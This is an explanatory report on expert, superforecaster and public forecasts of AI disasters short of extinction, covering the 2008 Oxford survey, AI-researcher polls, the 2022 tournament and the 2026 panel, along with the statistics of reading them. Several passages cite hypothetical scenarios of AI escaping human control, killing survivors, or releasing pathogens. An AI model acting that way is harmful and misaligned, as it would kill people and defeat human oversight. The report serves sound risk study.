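# Forecasts of AI Catastrophes Short of Human Extinction: Tournaments, Expert Panels and Surveys

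## What these forecasts ask and how to read them

Since 2008, several teams of researchers have asked experts and skilled forecasters how likely artificial intelligence is to cause a disaster above a stated size by a stated date. The sizes range from 50 deaths to human extinction, and the answers depend heavily on the size. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026. The median expert (the middle one when the experts are ranked by their answers) thought an AI-driven event would more likely than not kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The same panel gave a far lower probability to an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, even assuming rapid AI progress.

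Some of those forecasters expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything killed people on that scale. A warning shot is a harmful AI event that falls short of an irreversible disaster but could alert people to a larger danger. Whether the forecasts give any reason to expect one depends on details often left out of headlines, especially what counted as a disaster and which calculations are valid with the answers.

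### Who answers

A superforecaster is a generalist with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-run questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gives the label to people who finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a given year of a tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, and to top performers on the public site Good Judgment Open. Both contests dealt mainly with geopolitics, and the definition doesn't require knowledge of AI. Hadshar notes in a summary of a 2022 tournament that nobody has yet evaluated superforecasters on questions that run for decades.

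Domain experts are people the researchers chose for their knowledge of the subject, in this case AI or AI risk. Researchers differ considerably in whom they choose. Murphy and colleagues sought out more than 300 people whom policymakers would be most likely to consult: highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff at AI companies and policy researchers. By Williams's count, the 2022 tournament had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, but the experts came from several fields, and only about 30 AI experts answered the questions on AI catastrophe.

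"The public" also means different people in different studies. In the 2026 panel, it means about 1,400 people, whose answers the researchers reweight to match the US population. Many of them were especially engaged participants in earlier research, according to *Introducing LEAP*. In the 2022 tournament, it means college graduates, largely from the UK and the US, who answered a side survey.

### How the researchers ask

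The simplest design is a one-time poll. In *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) asked participants at a conference in Oxford for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. They advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". A poll like this is easy to run, but it records only one group's views at one time.

A tournament requires much more work from participants and pays for quality. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran from June to October 2022, participants forecast individually, then refined their forecasts in teams and wrote out their reasoning, with prizes for good rationales. FRI could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so for the distant questions it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting other forecasters' answers.

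FRI also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the source of the 2026 finding. LEAP has sent out monthly surveys since June 2025, and its organisers plan to repeat old questions from the second year on. Because a panel goes back to the same people, researchers can tell whether a higher number means that people changed their minds or that different people answered, which they can't do with two one-time polls of different groups.

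In a Delphi study, experts answer in several anonymous rounds, see each other's answers and reasons, and may revise their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study of 272 experts, run in late 2025. Anonymity keeps experts from deferring to the most eminent participant, and repeated rounds clear up disagreements that arise only because experts read a definition differently.

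Any of these designs can include conditional forecasts, which are probabilities given that some other event happens. LEAP's 2026 survey asked for the chance of catastrophe if AI progress is slow and again if it is rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) had earlier spent more than a year on "conditional trees", its method for generating such questions. Conditional answers are easy to misquote. For example, a hypothetical forecaster might put the risk at 10% if progress is rapid and 1% if it isn't, and give rapid progress a 20% chance. Their overall estimate of the risk is then 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1%, or 2.8%, so reporting "10%" as their view would overstate it more than threefold.

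### From 50 deaths to extinction

The threshold is the size of harm an event must reach to count. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, FRI's research director, recalls that definitions in earlier writing on AI risk ranged from people being annoyed by AI to extinction. The tournament's organisers spent about six months writing their own definitions.

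| Name | What counts | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Major harm event | An AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | LEAP, 2026 |
| One million deaths | Superintelligent AI kills at least 1 million people | Sandberg and Bostrom |
| "Catastrophic" on the Delphi scale | More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation | Saeri and colleagues |
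| Catastrophe (tournament definition) | Within a five-year period, more than 10% of those living when it began die | XPT and LEAP |
| One billion deaths | Superintelligent AI kills at least 1 billion people | Sandberg and Bostrom |
| Extinction (tournament definition) | The human population falls below 5,000 | XPT |

The Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) projects a world population of 8.2 billion for July 2026, so a catastrophe starting now would have to kill more than 820 million people to count. This threshold rises with the population, passing 900 million around 2039 and reaching a billion around 2060, when the bureau expects ten billion people. The 2008 survey's threshold of a billion deaths is stricter until then and looser for some decades afterwards.

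LEAP's higher threshold, 820 million deaths, is therefore more than 16 million times its lower one, 50. The death of everyone would be only ten times the higher threshold. A large drop in probability from the lower threshold to the higher one is not surprising, but it is harder to say how large the drop should be.

Death tolls don't capture every kind of disaster. Hadshar points out that the philosopher Toby Ord's "existential catastrophe" means the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which is broader than extinction. A world under permanent tyranny could qualify even with billions of people alive, so Ord's estimates aren't directly comparable to the tournament's.

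### Nested thresholds: the difference and the ratio

Each death threshold is a minimum, so a forecast of catastrophe includes extinction. An event that leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive has also killed more than a tenth of humanity. A forecaster therefore cannot consistently give extinction a higher probability than catastrophe.

Even a slow extinction this century would count as a catastrophe under the definition's five-year window. To fall from 8.2 billion to 5,000 within 75 years, the population would have to shrink by more than 60% in at least one of the fifteen five-year periods.

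Suppose a forecaster gives the following invented answers, all for AI and all by 2100: 50% for a major harm event, 5% for a catastrophe and 1% for extinction. Adding them up would count the same futures more than once. Subtracting gives the probability of a disaster that stops short of the next threshold:

- a major harm event but no catastrophe: 50% − 5% = 45%
- a catastrophe but not extinction: 5% − 1% = 4%
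- extinction: 1%
- none of these: 50%

These four do add up to 100%. Dividing the probability of a larger harm by that of the smaller harm that contains it gives the implied chance of escalation, which is how likely the larger harm is given that the smaller one has occurred. For this forecaster, that chance is 5/50, or 10%, from major harm event to catastrophe, and 1/5, or 20%, from catastrophe to extinction. Multiplying the two gives a 2% chance of escalation from a major harm event to extinction.

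"Escalation" is a slightly misleading word for this, because the ratio carries no information about the order of events. If the first serious AI accident kills everyone, it counts as a major harm event, a catastrophe and an extinction at once, though nothing escalated and nobody had a warning. If a catastrophe in 2040 is followed by extinction in 2070, that outcome falls in the 1%, not the 4%, even though people did have a warning. The ratio is also not the chance that any given major harm event will be a catastrophe. Someone who expects twenty major harm events this century, and sees a 10% chance that at least one of them will be a catastrophe, thinks that any single one is very unlikely to be.

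Dividing one forecast by another also requires both to have the same cause, deadline and assumptions. For the 2026 panel, FRI published separate catastrophe forecasts for slow and rapid progress, but its headline figure for major harm events isn't conditional on the pace of progress. Dividing the rapid-progress catastrophe figure by that headline figure therefore combines forecasts made under different assumptions.

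### Medians, means and whose ratio it is

Most of these studies report each group's median answer. Suppose five forecasters put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 50%. The mean is 10.7%, far above four of the five forecasts. The median is 1%, and it would stay there if the most worried forecaster moved from 50% to 90%. There is also some evidence that medians are accurate. Murphy and colleagues note that research on combining forecasts repeatedly finds that a simple median does well. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute's later check of the tournament, the median was roughly one standard deviation more accurate than the individual forecasters.

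When answers have to sum to 100%, their medians may not. If three people each give 80% to a different one of three outcomes and 10% to each of the other two, the median for every outcome is 10%, and the medians sum to only 30%. LEAP's organisers switch to means for questions of this kind. Saeri and colleagues also use means, since their experts spread probability over five levels of severity from negligible to catastrophic. A few very worried experts will raise the mean probability of a catastrophic outcome, so a Delphi mean can exceed a LEAP median even where the typical members of the two groups agree.

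Ratios bring a subtler problem. Here are three invented forecasters:

| Forecaster | Catastrophe | Extinction | Own ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 1% | 50% |
| B | 10% | 0.5% | 5% |
| C | 20% | 16% | 80% |
| Median | 10% | 1% | 50% |

Dividing the median for extinction by the median for catastrophe gives 10%. None of the three believes that, and the median of their individual ratios is 50%. The error arises because the person with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. In the XPT, the group of respondents also differed slightly between questions, with 30 AI experts answering on catastrophe and 29 on extinction.

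The solution is to calculate each person's ratio and then take the median, as the Forecasting Research Institute did in 2026 when it estimated the share of all catastrophic risk that its experts attribute to AI. When only group medians are available, the ratio of medians is a rough guide, and it is least reliable where people disagree most. Differences between medians have the same weakness. Very small probabilities make the problem worse, because a forecaster who wavers between 0.1% and 0.2% for extinction changes the ratio by a factor of two. Karger concedes that researchers don't yet know how to elicit forecasts of such unlikely events well.

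### Deaths or dollars

Two of the thresholds can be met by either deaths or financial losses. Both set the losses at $100 billion, about five times the nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses that the FBI reported for 2025, but their death counts differ by a factor of 20,000. LEAP's major harm event equates $100 billion with 50 deaths, or $2 billion per death, while the Delphi scale equates it with a million deaths, or $100,000 per death.

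The two studies probably differ in whether the death threshold or the financial one is easier to reach. A single bad transport accident can kill fifty people, and many events would kill that many long before they cost $100 billion. Few disasters have killed a million people, but fraud or outages could add up to $100 billion in losses while killing hardly anyone. The instructions in MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap* made the threshold easier still to reach, because the Delphi experts had to use the highest level that any type of harm would reach. Global loss of privacy was enough for the top level. Saeri and colleagues concede that the harms listed at one level may not be equivalent, and suggest that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

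A threshold that either deaths or financial damage can meet also makes the implied chance of escalation harder to interpret. In the earlier example, a forecaster gives 50% to a major harm event and 5% to a catastrophe, which implies a 10% chance of escalation. If 30 of the 50 points are for financial disasters that kill fewer than 50 people, the chance of an event that kills at least 50 is 20%, and the implied chance that such an event becomes a catastrophe is 25%. LEAP publishes a single median covering both deaths and financial damage, so readers can't tell how much of it is for purely financial disasters.

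## The 2008 Oxford survey and other one-time polls

In July 2008 the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford University, held a four-day conference on global catastrophic risks and surveyed participants. Speakers covered topics including asteroids, the 1918 influenza, nuclear terrorism and insurance, and only one talk had artificial intelligence in its title. The survey's answers on AI therefore probably came mostly from people who knew more about other subjects. Sandberg and Bostrom, who reported the results, called the survey informal and didn't state how many people filled it in.

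For each of eight hazards, participants gave their best guess at the chance that it would kill at least a million people, at least a billion people, and everyone before 2100. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction from any cause was 19%. The last two columns of the table give the implied chance of escalation from each death toll to the next, as a ratio of medians.

| Hazard | 1 million dead | 1 billion dead | Extinction | Million to billion | Billion to extinction |
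|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI (total killed) | 10% | 5% | 5% | 50% | 100% |
| Molecular nanotech weapons (number killed) | 25% | 10% | 5% | 40% | 50% |
| Nanotech accident (single biggest) | 5% | 1% | 0.5% | 20% | 50% |
| Engineered pandemic (single biggest) | 30% | 10% | 2% | 33% | 20% |
| All wars, including civil wars (total killed) | 98% | 30% | 4% | 31% | 13% |
| All nuclear wars (total killed) | 30% | 10% | 1% | 33% | 10% |
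| All acts of nuclear terrorism (total killed) | 15% | 1% | 0.03% | 7% | 3% |
| Natural pandemic (single biggest) | 60% | 5% | 0.05% | 8% | 1% |

AI is the only hazard for which the median probability of extinction is as high as that of a billion deaths. Subtracting the medians gives five percentage points for an AI death toll between a million and a billion, zero for a toll above a billion with survivors, and five for extinction. For nuclear war, the same subtraction gives 20, 9 and 1.

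The rows don't all count deaths in the same way. For AI, wars and nuclear terrorism, participants estimated the total killed over the whole period, so a million deaths could build up across many incidents. For pandemics and nanotech accidents, only the single worst event counted. The AI row also covers only superintelligent systems, so anyone who expected ordinary military AI to kill millions would have had to count those deaths under wars.

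Doubt about whether superintelligence will exist by 2100 lowers all three AI figures but doesn't change the ratios between them. Suppose someone gives superintelligence a 50% chance of arriving in time and, if it does, a 20% chance of killing a billion people and a 10% chance of killing everyone. Their answers are 10% and 5%, and the second is half the first, just as it would be if superintelligence were certain to arrive. Scepticism about the technology therefore can't explain why the AI figures stop falling as the death toll rises, though it can explain why they are low.

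### Why the AI figures stop falling

Read literally, the medians imply that the group thought an AI disaster could stop at a few million deaths but not at a few billion. A coherent argument supports that view. Wars end when one side gives up, and epidemics slow down as they run short of people to infect, so both usually leave survivors. A superintelligent system with a reason to kill people could track the survivors down, and a system able to kill a billion people against their resistance could probably kill the rest. Half of the 10% is for a death toll under a billion, though, so the medians don't fit a strict all-or-nothing view, which would make all three AI medians equal.

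The two nanotechnology rows follow AI, each with an implied 50% chance that a catastrophe killing a billion people would lead to extinction. Molecular nanotechnology, hypothetical machinery that builds things atom by atom, did not exist in 2008, and neither did superintelligence. People can use the historical record to judge how rare the largest wars and epidemics are. Without such a record for AI or nanotechnology, some participants may have had a single vague sense of danger and given similar numbers at every threshold.

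Rounding could also produce a tie. People tend to answer with numbers like 1%, 5% and 10%, so a participant who thought extinction slightly less likely than a billion deaths may have given 5% for both. Rounding could hide a fall from 6% to 4%, but hardly a tenfold fall like the one for nuclear war.

Then there are the blanks. Sandberg and Bostrom left out non-responses, and warned that some of them might have meant zero rather than no opinion. Here are seven invented participants, two of whom skip the extinction question because they consider extinction impossible:

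| Participant | 1 billion dead | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | (blank) |
| B | 2% | (blank) |
| C | 3% | 1% |
| D | 5% | 3% |
| E | 10% | 5% |
| F | 20% | 15% |
| G | 30% | 25% |
| Median of the answers given | 5% | 5% |

Everyone here thinks extinction is less likely than a billion deaths, yet the medians are equal. Counting the two blanks as zeros lowers the median for extinction to 3%. In a small sample, a few blanks or unusual participants are enough to distort the medians this way. Sandberg and Bostrom plotted the individual answers as grey dots, but the dots don't show which answers came from the same person, so readers can't use them to calculate each participant's ratio.

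The median for extinction by nanotech weapons (5%) is also hard to reconcile with the lower median for extinction in all wars (4%), since nearly any use of such weapons on that scale would be a war. Small differences between these medians, or the lack of one, are therefore weak evidence. The large difference between AI and nuclear war, 100% against 10% at the last step, is harder to explain by rounding and blank answers. It's reasonable to conclude that the participants thought a large AI catastrophe was unusually likely to end in extinction, but not that they saw no chance of survivors.

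Sandberg and Bostrom named several biases as well. Unpacking bias leads people to judge an outcome more probable when someone spells out the particular ways it could happen. The availability heuristic leads people to judge things more likely when examples come easily to mind. The two also listed "old-fashioned optimism and pessimism". These would probably push all the figures for a hazard up or down together, so they matter more for the 5% itself than for the ratio.

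The availability heuristic is especially likely to affect a poll at a conference, and a recent study suggests how large the effect might be. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) polled 89 people before and after an event of about an hour at Harvard about a book in which Soares and a co-author argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. They asked how likely extinction or severe disempowerment would be if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their answer and none lowered it. The Oxford participants had several days of talks about disasters, and Sandberg and Bostrom don't record when during the conference people answered.

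### Polls that go straight to the worst case

Most later polls of AI researchers have no equivalent of the 2008 survey's columns for a million and a billion deaths. Müller and Bostrom ran one such poll in 2012 and 2013, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They invited 549 people from four groups and received 170 responses. Respondents assumed that "high-level machine intelligence", a system able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, would exist at some point. They then divided 100 percentage points among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

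On average, respondents put 18% on the worst outcome and 13% on the next worst, "on balance bad". The average for the worst outcome depended heavily on the group:

- 24% among people who had attended conferences in Oxford on artificial general intelligence (AI with broad, human-like abilities) and its risks
- 18% among attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI
- 8% among the 100 most-cited AI authors
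- 6% among members of a Greek AI association

The first of these groups supplied 72 of the 170 responses, partly because 65% of its members answered, compared with 10% of the Greek association. Müller and Bostrom had organised the conferences that the first two groups attended. They knew that people who found the whole idea confused might not reply. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, refused because he considered the questionnaire biased. To test whether sceptics were less likely to reply, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 randomly chosen non-respondents for an answer. Only three gave one, which was too few to tell.

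The 18% isn't comparable with the 5% from Oxford. It is a mean, has no deadline, and is conditional on the technology existing. It also covers existential catastrophe, the survey's worst category, which is broader than extinction.

A more basic obstacle to estimating intermediate harm is that respondents were judging the overall impact in the long run. Suppose an AI system kills ten million people in 2045, governments respond well, and the following centuries are extremely good. A respondent who expects exactly that should choose "extremely good". "On balance bad" could mean a billion deaths followed by a partial recovery, or centuries of mild disappointment in which nobody dies. Even a perfect record of everyone's answers wouldn't show how likely they thought a disaster with ten million deaths was.

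In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked a much larger group about nearly the same five outcomes, and their question has the same limitation. In October 2023 they surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. They used a more demanding definition of high-level machine intelligence (machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers) and changed the worst category to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Respondents gave that category a median probability of 5% and a mean of 9%.

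That median was also 5% in the team's 2016 and 2022 surveys, but the mean fell from 14% to 9% between 2022 and 2023. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports a separate 2019 survey with a median of 2%, and 10% for "on balance bad".

Grace and colleagues also asked directly about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They wrote three versions and gave each respondent only one:

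| Cause and deadline in the 2023 question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI, no deadline | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The third version's median is twice the first's, although it should be lower, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could end in extinction. Unpacking bias would have this effect, so the result suggests that Sandberg and Bostrom were right to worry about it. The medians in the first two rows are both 5%, although anyone who gives extinction some chance of coming more than a century from now should give a lower answer with the deadline than without it. Since that tie occurred in groups of more than 600 people, the 2008 tie at 5% among the participants at one conference is not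 very surprising.

These questions are no better than the five outcomes at measuring intermediate harm, and "disempowerment" even includes futures where nobody dies. Grace and colleagues came closest to asking about intermediate harm with a list of eleven worrying scenarios, which 1,345 of the respondents rated by how much concern each deserves over the next thirty years. For example, 73% thought "substantial" or "extreme" concern appropriate for AI that lets dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. But the ratings aren't tied to a death toll, and Grace and colleagues acknowledge that a respondent might rate a scenario highly because it would be disastrous, because it is likely, or both.

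Critics have also questioned who takes part and how carefully they think about their answers. Mitchell, a researcher who ignored the invitation, guessed in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that junior people would be more likely to respond. The concern was reasonable given the 15% response rate, but in the peer-reviewed version of the study, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report that seniority had little effect on answers about extremely bad outcomes. Dietterich, another researcher, doubted that most respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis", and the results in the table lend some support to that objection.

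The peer-reviewed version came out in October 2025, but its most recent survey is still the one from 2023. In July 2025, Grace replied to a question on an online forum, AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025), that results from a 2024 survey should be out soon. The 2023 answers may no longer represent the field. About 35% of respondents then said that slower AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. In November 2026, Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The two questions are too different to show whether opinion changed, and a policy preference can't be converted into a probability of disaster.

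### Worries without a size, and a size without a probability

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object to asking researchers for probabilities of extinction. They argue that asking for them treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, hides their uncertainty and shuts out other ways of thinking about risk. In the summer of 2024 they instead asked AI researchers to say in their own words what one thing worried them most. They analysed 4,260 completed surveys and sorted the written answers into categories. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. Only 3% named existential risk.

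O'Donovan and colleagues treat the 3% as a corrective to the attention extinction receives. It shows that few researchers think first of extinction, but it doesn't contradict a median forecast of 5%, because someone can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. The complaint about hidden uncertainty is only partly fair to Grace and colleagues, whose respondents divided probability among five outcomes. In 2023, 64% of them gave some probability to both the best and worst outcomes.

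The open question let researchers bring up harms of any size, but we can't tell from their answers how large a harm they had in mind, because a term like "malicious use" covers both a forged video and an engineered plague.

One poll did set a threshold between everyday harm and extinction. In May and June 2022, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed people working on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. It asked if they found it "plausible" that AI decisions could lead this century to a catastrophe "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". Of those who took a side, 36% agreed at least weakly. The results cover 327 researchers, about 5% of the people who met the survey's publication requirement.

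The 36% is the share of respondents who agreed with the statement, not the chance of a catastrophe. A researcher who puts that chance at 1% and one who puts it at 40% could both call it plausible. The threshold is also vague, because Michael and colleagues didn't say how many people an all-out nuclear war would kill, whereas the XPT set a minimum of a tenth of humanity. And because "at least as bad" includes extinction, a respondent who expected AI to kill either everyone or nobody could agree with the statement, as could one who expected a billion deaths and a recovery.

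Respondents criticised this question heavily. Some objected that AI systems don't make decisions of their own, since people choose the data, the design and where to use them. Others found the comparison to nuclear war far too strong and said they would have agreed with a milder one. Michael and colleagues infer that more than 36% of researchers were seriously concerned about harm from AI. They don't know how many more, because they didn't ask about any less severe harm.

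## The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

FRI began its tournament shortly after Michael and colleagues asked NLP researchers whether a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war was plausible. FRI asked a smaller group to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity, and of human extinction, and had them debate both questions for about four months. The 169 participants included 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Hadshar reverses these two numbers, but also lists 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions, which would be impossible if only 80 had taken part.

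Karger and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who began planning the tournament in 2021, had found little to build on. Karger mentioned two sources to Rodriguez and Harris: Toby Ord's personal estimates, and a conference survey, presumably the Oxford one, where people had "really quickly written down their forecasts". The XPT was meant to be slower. It ran in four stages:

1. Participants forecast alone, before seeing anyone else's numbers.
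2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, experts joined teams of experts from all the fields, and both revised their forecasts.
3. FRI merged the superforecaster teams with expert teams, and the members debated and revised again.
4. Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and could update one last time.

The first answers were private, so comparing them with the final ones gives a rough measure of how much four months of discussion changed participants' forecasts. Participants had to explain their forecasts at every stage and wrote more than five million words. FRI paid cash prizes to participants whose teammates voted their comments and explanations the most useful.

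All participants answered the questions about catastrophe and extinction, plus a random selection from 45 questions about nearer-term events, such as the cost of the largest AI training run. The organisers asked them to spend at least three hours a week on the tournament and offered between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy.

### Paying for forecasts of 2100

FRI could pay directly for accuracy on the nearer questions. It put money in escrow for bonuses in 2024 and 2030, using a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. For dates after 2030, it used reciprocal scoring. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had proposed pairing each distant question with one that the organisers could settle almost at once, by asking forecasters to predict what the other forecasters would say.

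*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) uses an example to explain why guessing other people's guesses could lead forecasters to the truth. Three forecasters must predict how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can make no effort and answer 0, do a quick web search and answer 100 million, or build a serious model and answer 500 million. They can't confer, and they win a prize only if all three answers match.

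If everyone answers 0, everyone wins and nobody gains by switching, so lazy agreement is stable. Agreement on either of the other numbers is stable too. But if Bob and Charlie know that one of the three always does the serious work, a lazy answer can no longer match all the others. They can only win by doing the work too, so all three arrive at 500 million.

The argument holds only if everyone who does the work expects the others who do it to reach the same answer. That is a strong assumption for AI risk, since the superforecasters' and AI experts' final tournament forecasts of extinction from AI differed by a factor of about eight.

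The 2021 paper recommends a gentler rule for real tournaments. The organisers split the forecasters into two teams, and each person's prize shrinks with the square of the distance between their prediction and the other team's median. If that median is 3%, someone who predicts 7% is twice as far off as someone who predicts 5%, and so earns a quarter as much.

Some evidence suggests that the method works. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris about an experiment in which 1,500 members of the public, in three groups of 500, answered short-run questions. People rewarded for predicting superforecasters' answers were about as accurate as people rewarded for predicting the truth, and both groups were more accurate than the group with no such reward. But the researchers could check those forecasts soon afterwards, which nobody can do with forecasts of 2100.

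In the XPT, participants gave three numbers for each long-run question: their own forecast, a prediction of what superforecasters would say and a prediction of what experts would say. Only the two predictions were scored. For example, a participant who put the chance of extinction from AI at 10%, but predicted 0.5% for superforecasters and 4% for experts, would score well because the actual medians were 0.38% and 3%. Participants therefore had no reason to shift their own forecasts towards the group's, but they also earned nothing for accurate ones. FRI mostly reports these unrewarded personal forecasts. They were incentivised, as Hadshar describes them, only in the indirect sense that predicting what careful people will say may make a forecaster think more carefully too.

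One weakness that matters for AI is that someone who knows a relevant fact the other team doesn't earns more by leaving it out of their prediction. Karger and colleagues respond that large teams will usually find the fact: if each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9 to the 50th power, or about 0.5%. This argument works for an untranslated news article, but it's less reassuring for a technical judgement about machine learning, which 50 generalists might all read and discount for the same reason.

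### What had to happen, and what had to cause it

The extinction question was how likely it is that AI "will cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000", with separate answers for 2030, 2050 and 2100. The catastrophe question also required that AI cause the deaths. The tournament used similar causal wording in a related question, quoted in Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), about whether a genetically engineered pathogen "will be the cause of death", within a five-year period, for more than 1% of the people alive at the start.

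A war or plague shouldn't count as an AI catastrophe, then, merely because it happens in a world full of AI. But participants' scenarios included indirect harms as well as machines that kill people directly. In some, militaries start a nuclear war by accident after using AI in their planning, and in others an AI system designs or releases a pathogen. A nuclear war that begins because an AI system misreads a radar signal could plausibly count as both an AI catastrophe and a nuclear one, so the tournament's categories may overlap.

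### The medians for 2100

The figures for all experts and any cause come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, and the rest from Hadshar.

| Cause of the harm, by 2100 | Whose median | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI experts (30 and 29 people) | 12% | 3% |
| AI | Superforecasters (88) | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% |
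| Pathogens, natural and engineered | Superforecasters | 1.8% | 0.012% |
| Causes outside human control, such as asteroids | Superforecasters | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| Any cause | Superforecasters | 9.05% | 1% |
| Any cause | Experts from all fields | 20% | 6% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was five times as likely as nuclear weapons to kill nearly everyone. Both groups thought AI was clearly less likely to cause extinction than a catastrophe, whereas the Oxford participants' median probabilities were the same for AI killing a billion people and for AI causing extinction.

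The superforecasters' medians for the separate causes of catastrophe add up to about 8%, a little under their median of 9.05% for any cause, which FRI asked for separately. The pathogen figures come from a survey after the tournament, because the funders worried that months of discussion about engineered pathogens might give someone dangerous ideas.

General pessimism alone doesn't explain the AI experts' higher forecasts. Experts and superforecasters gave almost identical probabilities, about 0.004%, for extinction from causes outside human control. For those causes, forecasters can start from data on how often asteroids have hit the Earth, as Karger pointed out to Rodriguez and Harris, but they have no such record for AI.

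A side survey of the public gives some reason to doubt the difference between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3%. The median respondent first put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 2%. FRI then showed the same people a list of rare events with known probabilities, such as death by lightning, and their median fell to one in 30 million. When FRI removed the rarest events from the list, several respondents picked the lowest number still on it. As of Karger's 2024 interview, FRI had not tried this on experts or superforecasters. They probably have firmer views than the public, but even a much smaller effect could matter.

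The experts may have had their own anchor in the tournament's background material. A commenter on Hadshar's post listed the seven earlier estimates of AI risk it contained, and four were exactly 5%. The AI experts' forecast for extinction started at 6% and finished at 3%. The superforecasters had the same material but finished far below 5%, so the list can't have determined everyone's answer.

### The people who best predicted everyone else

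Reciprocal scores also give FRI a way to pick out participants who might deserve more weight. Hadshar reports medians for the top-scoring fifth of each group:

| Top fifth by reciprocal score | Catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Extinction from AI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (16) | 1.82% | 0.088% |
| AI experts (5) | 3% | 0.24% |

The AI experts who best predicted other forecasters' answers gave estimates much closer to the superforecasters' than to those of the other AI experts, whose medians were 12% for catastrophe and 3% for extinction. If skill at predicting other forecasters carries over to predicting events, this is a reason to prefer the lower estimates.

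But the superforecasters' advantage in reciprocal scoring came from predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community and have spent years discussing forecasts with each other, so they may already have known each other's views. That doesn't explain why the high-scoring experts were less worried than other experts, but there were only five high-scoring experts.

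The scoring may also work against people with high estimates, whether or not they are right. Suppose two people let their own opinion colour their guess at the experts' median of 3%. One thinks the risk is close to zero and guesses 1%. The other thinks it's 30% and guesses 12%. Their errors are two and nine points, so under the squared-distance rule from the 2021 paper the second person would earn about a twentieth as much as the first. Something like this seems to have happened. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the participants most worried about AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk, though this is little evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

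### Could AI kill a tenth of humanity?

Each team wrote up its members' main arguments, and Hadshar collects them. Much of the argument about catastrophe was over whether people would put AI in charge of things that are already dangerous. Some forecasters expected armed forces to adopt AI for strategic planning without properly understanding it, which would make nuclear war more likely. Others worried that even an AI system without general intelligence could do great damage in energy, food supply or finance. One team thought control over supply chains would be enough to cause a catastrophe, given the disruption during COVID.

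Sceptics expected people to see these dangers coming and keep humans in the loop. One team argued that nobody has a reason to give AI control of nuclear weapons, because missiles take time to arrive, so a faster decision gains little, and a misread sensor could be fatal. Another team reported that militaries were already looking for ways to respond faster to a suspected attack. The teams can both be right, since the sceptics had a good argument that handing over control would be foolish, but militaries might do it anyway.

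Several forecasters thought an AI system might release a deadly pathogen, by accident or on purpose. The best reply was that designing a new pathogen takes many experiments as well as intelligence. One team doubted that any actor, however clever, could build and spread a pathogen that kills 10% of humanity while people resist. Another team noted that AI might speed up the development of vaccines as well as weapons, but conceded that producing enough doses would take time.

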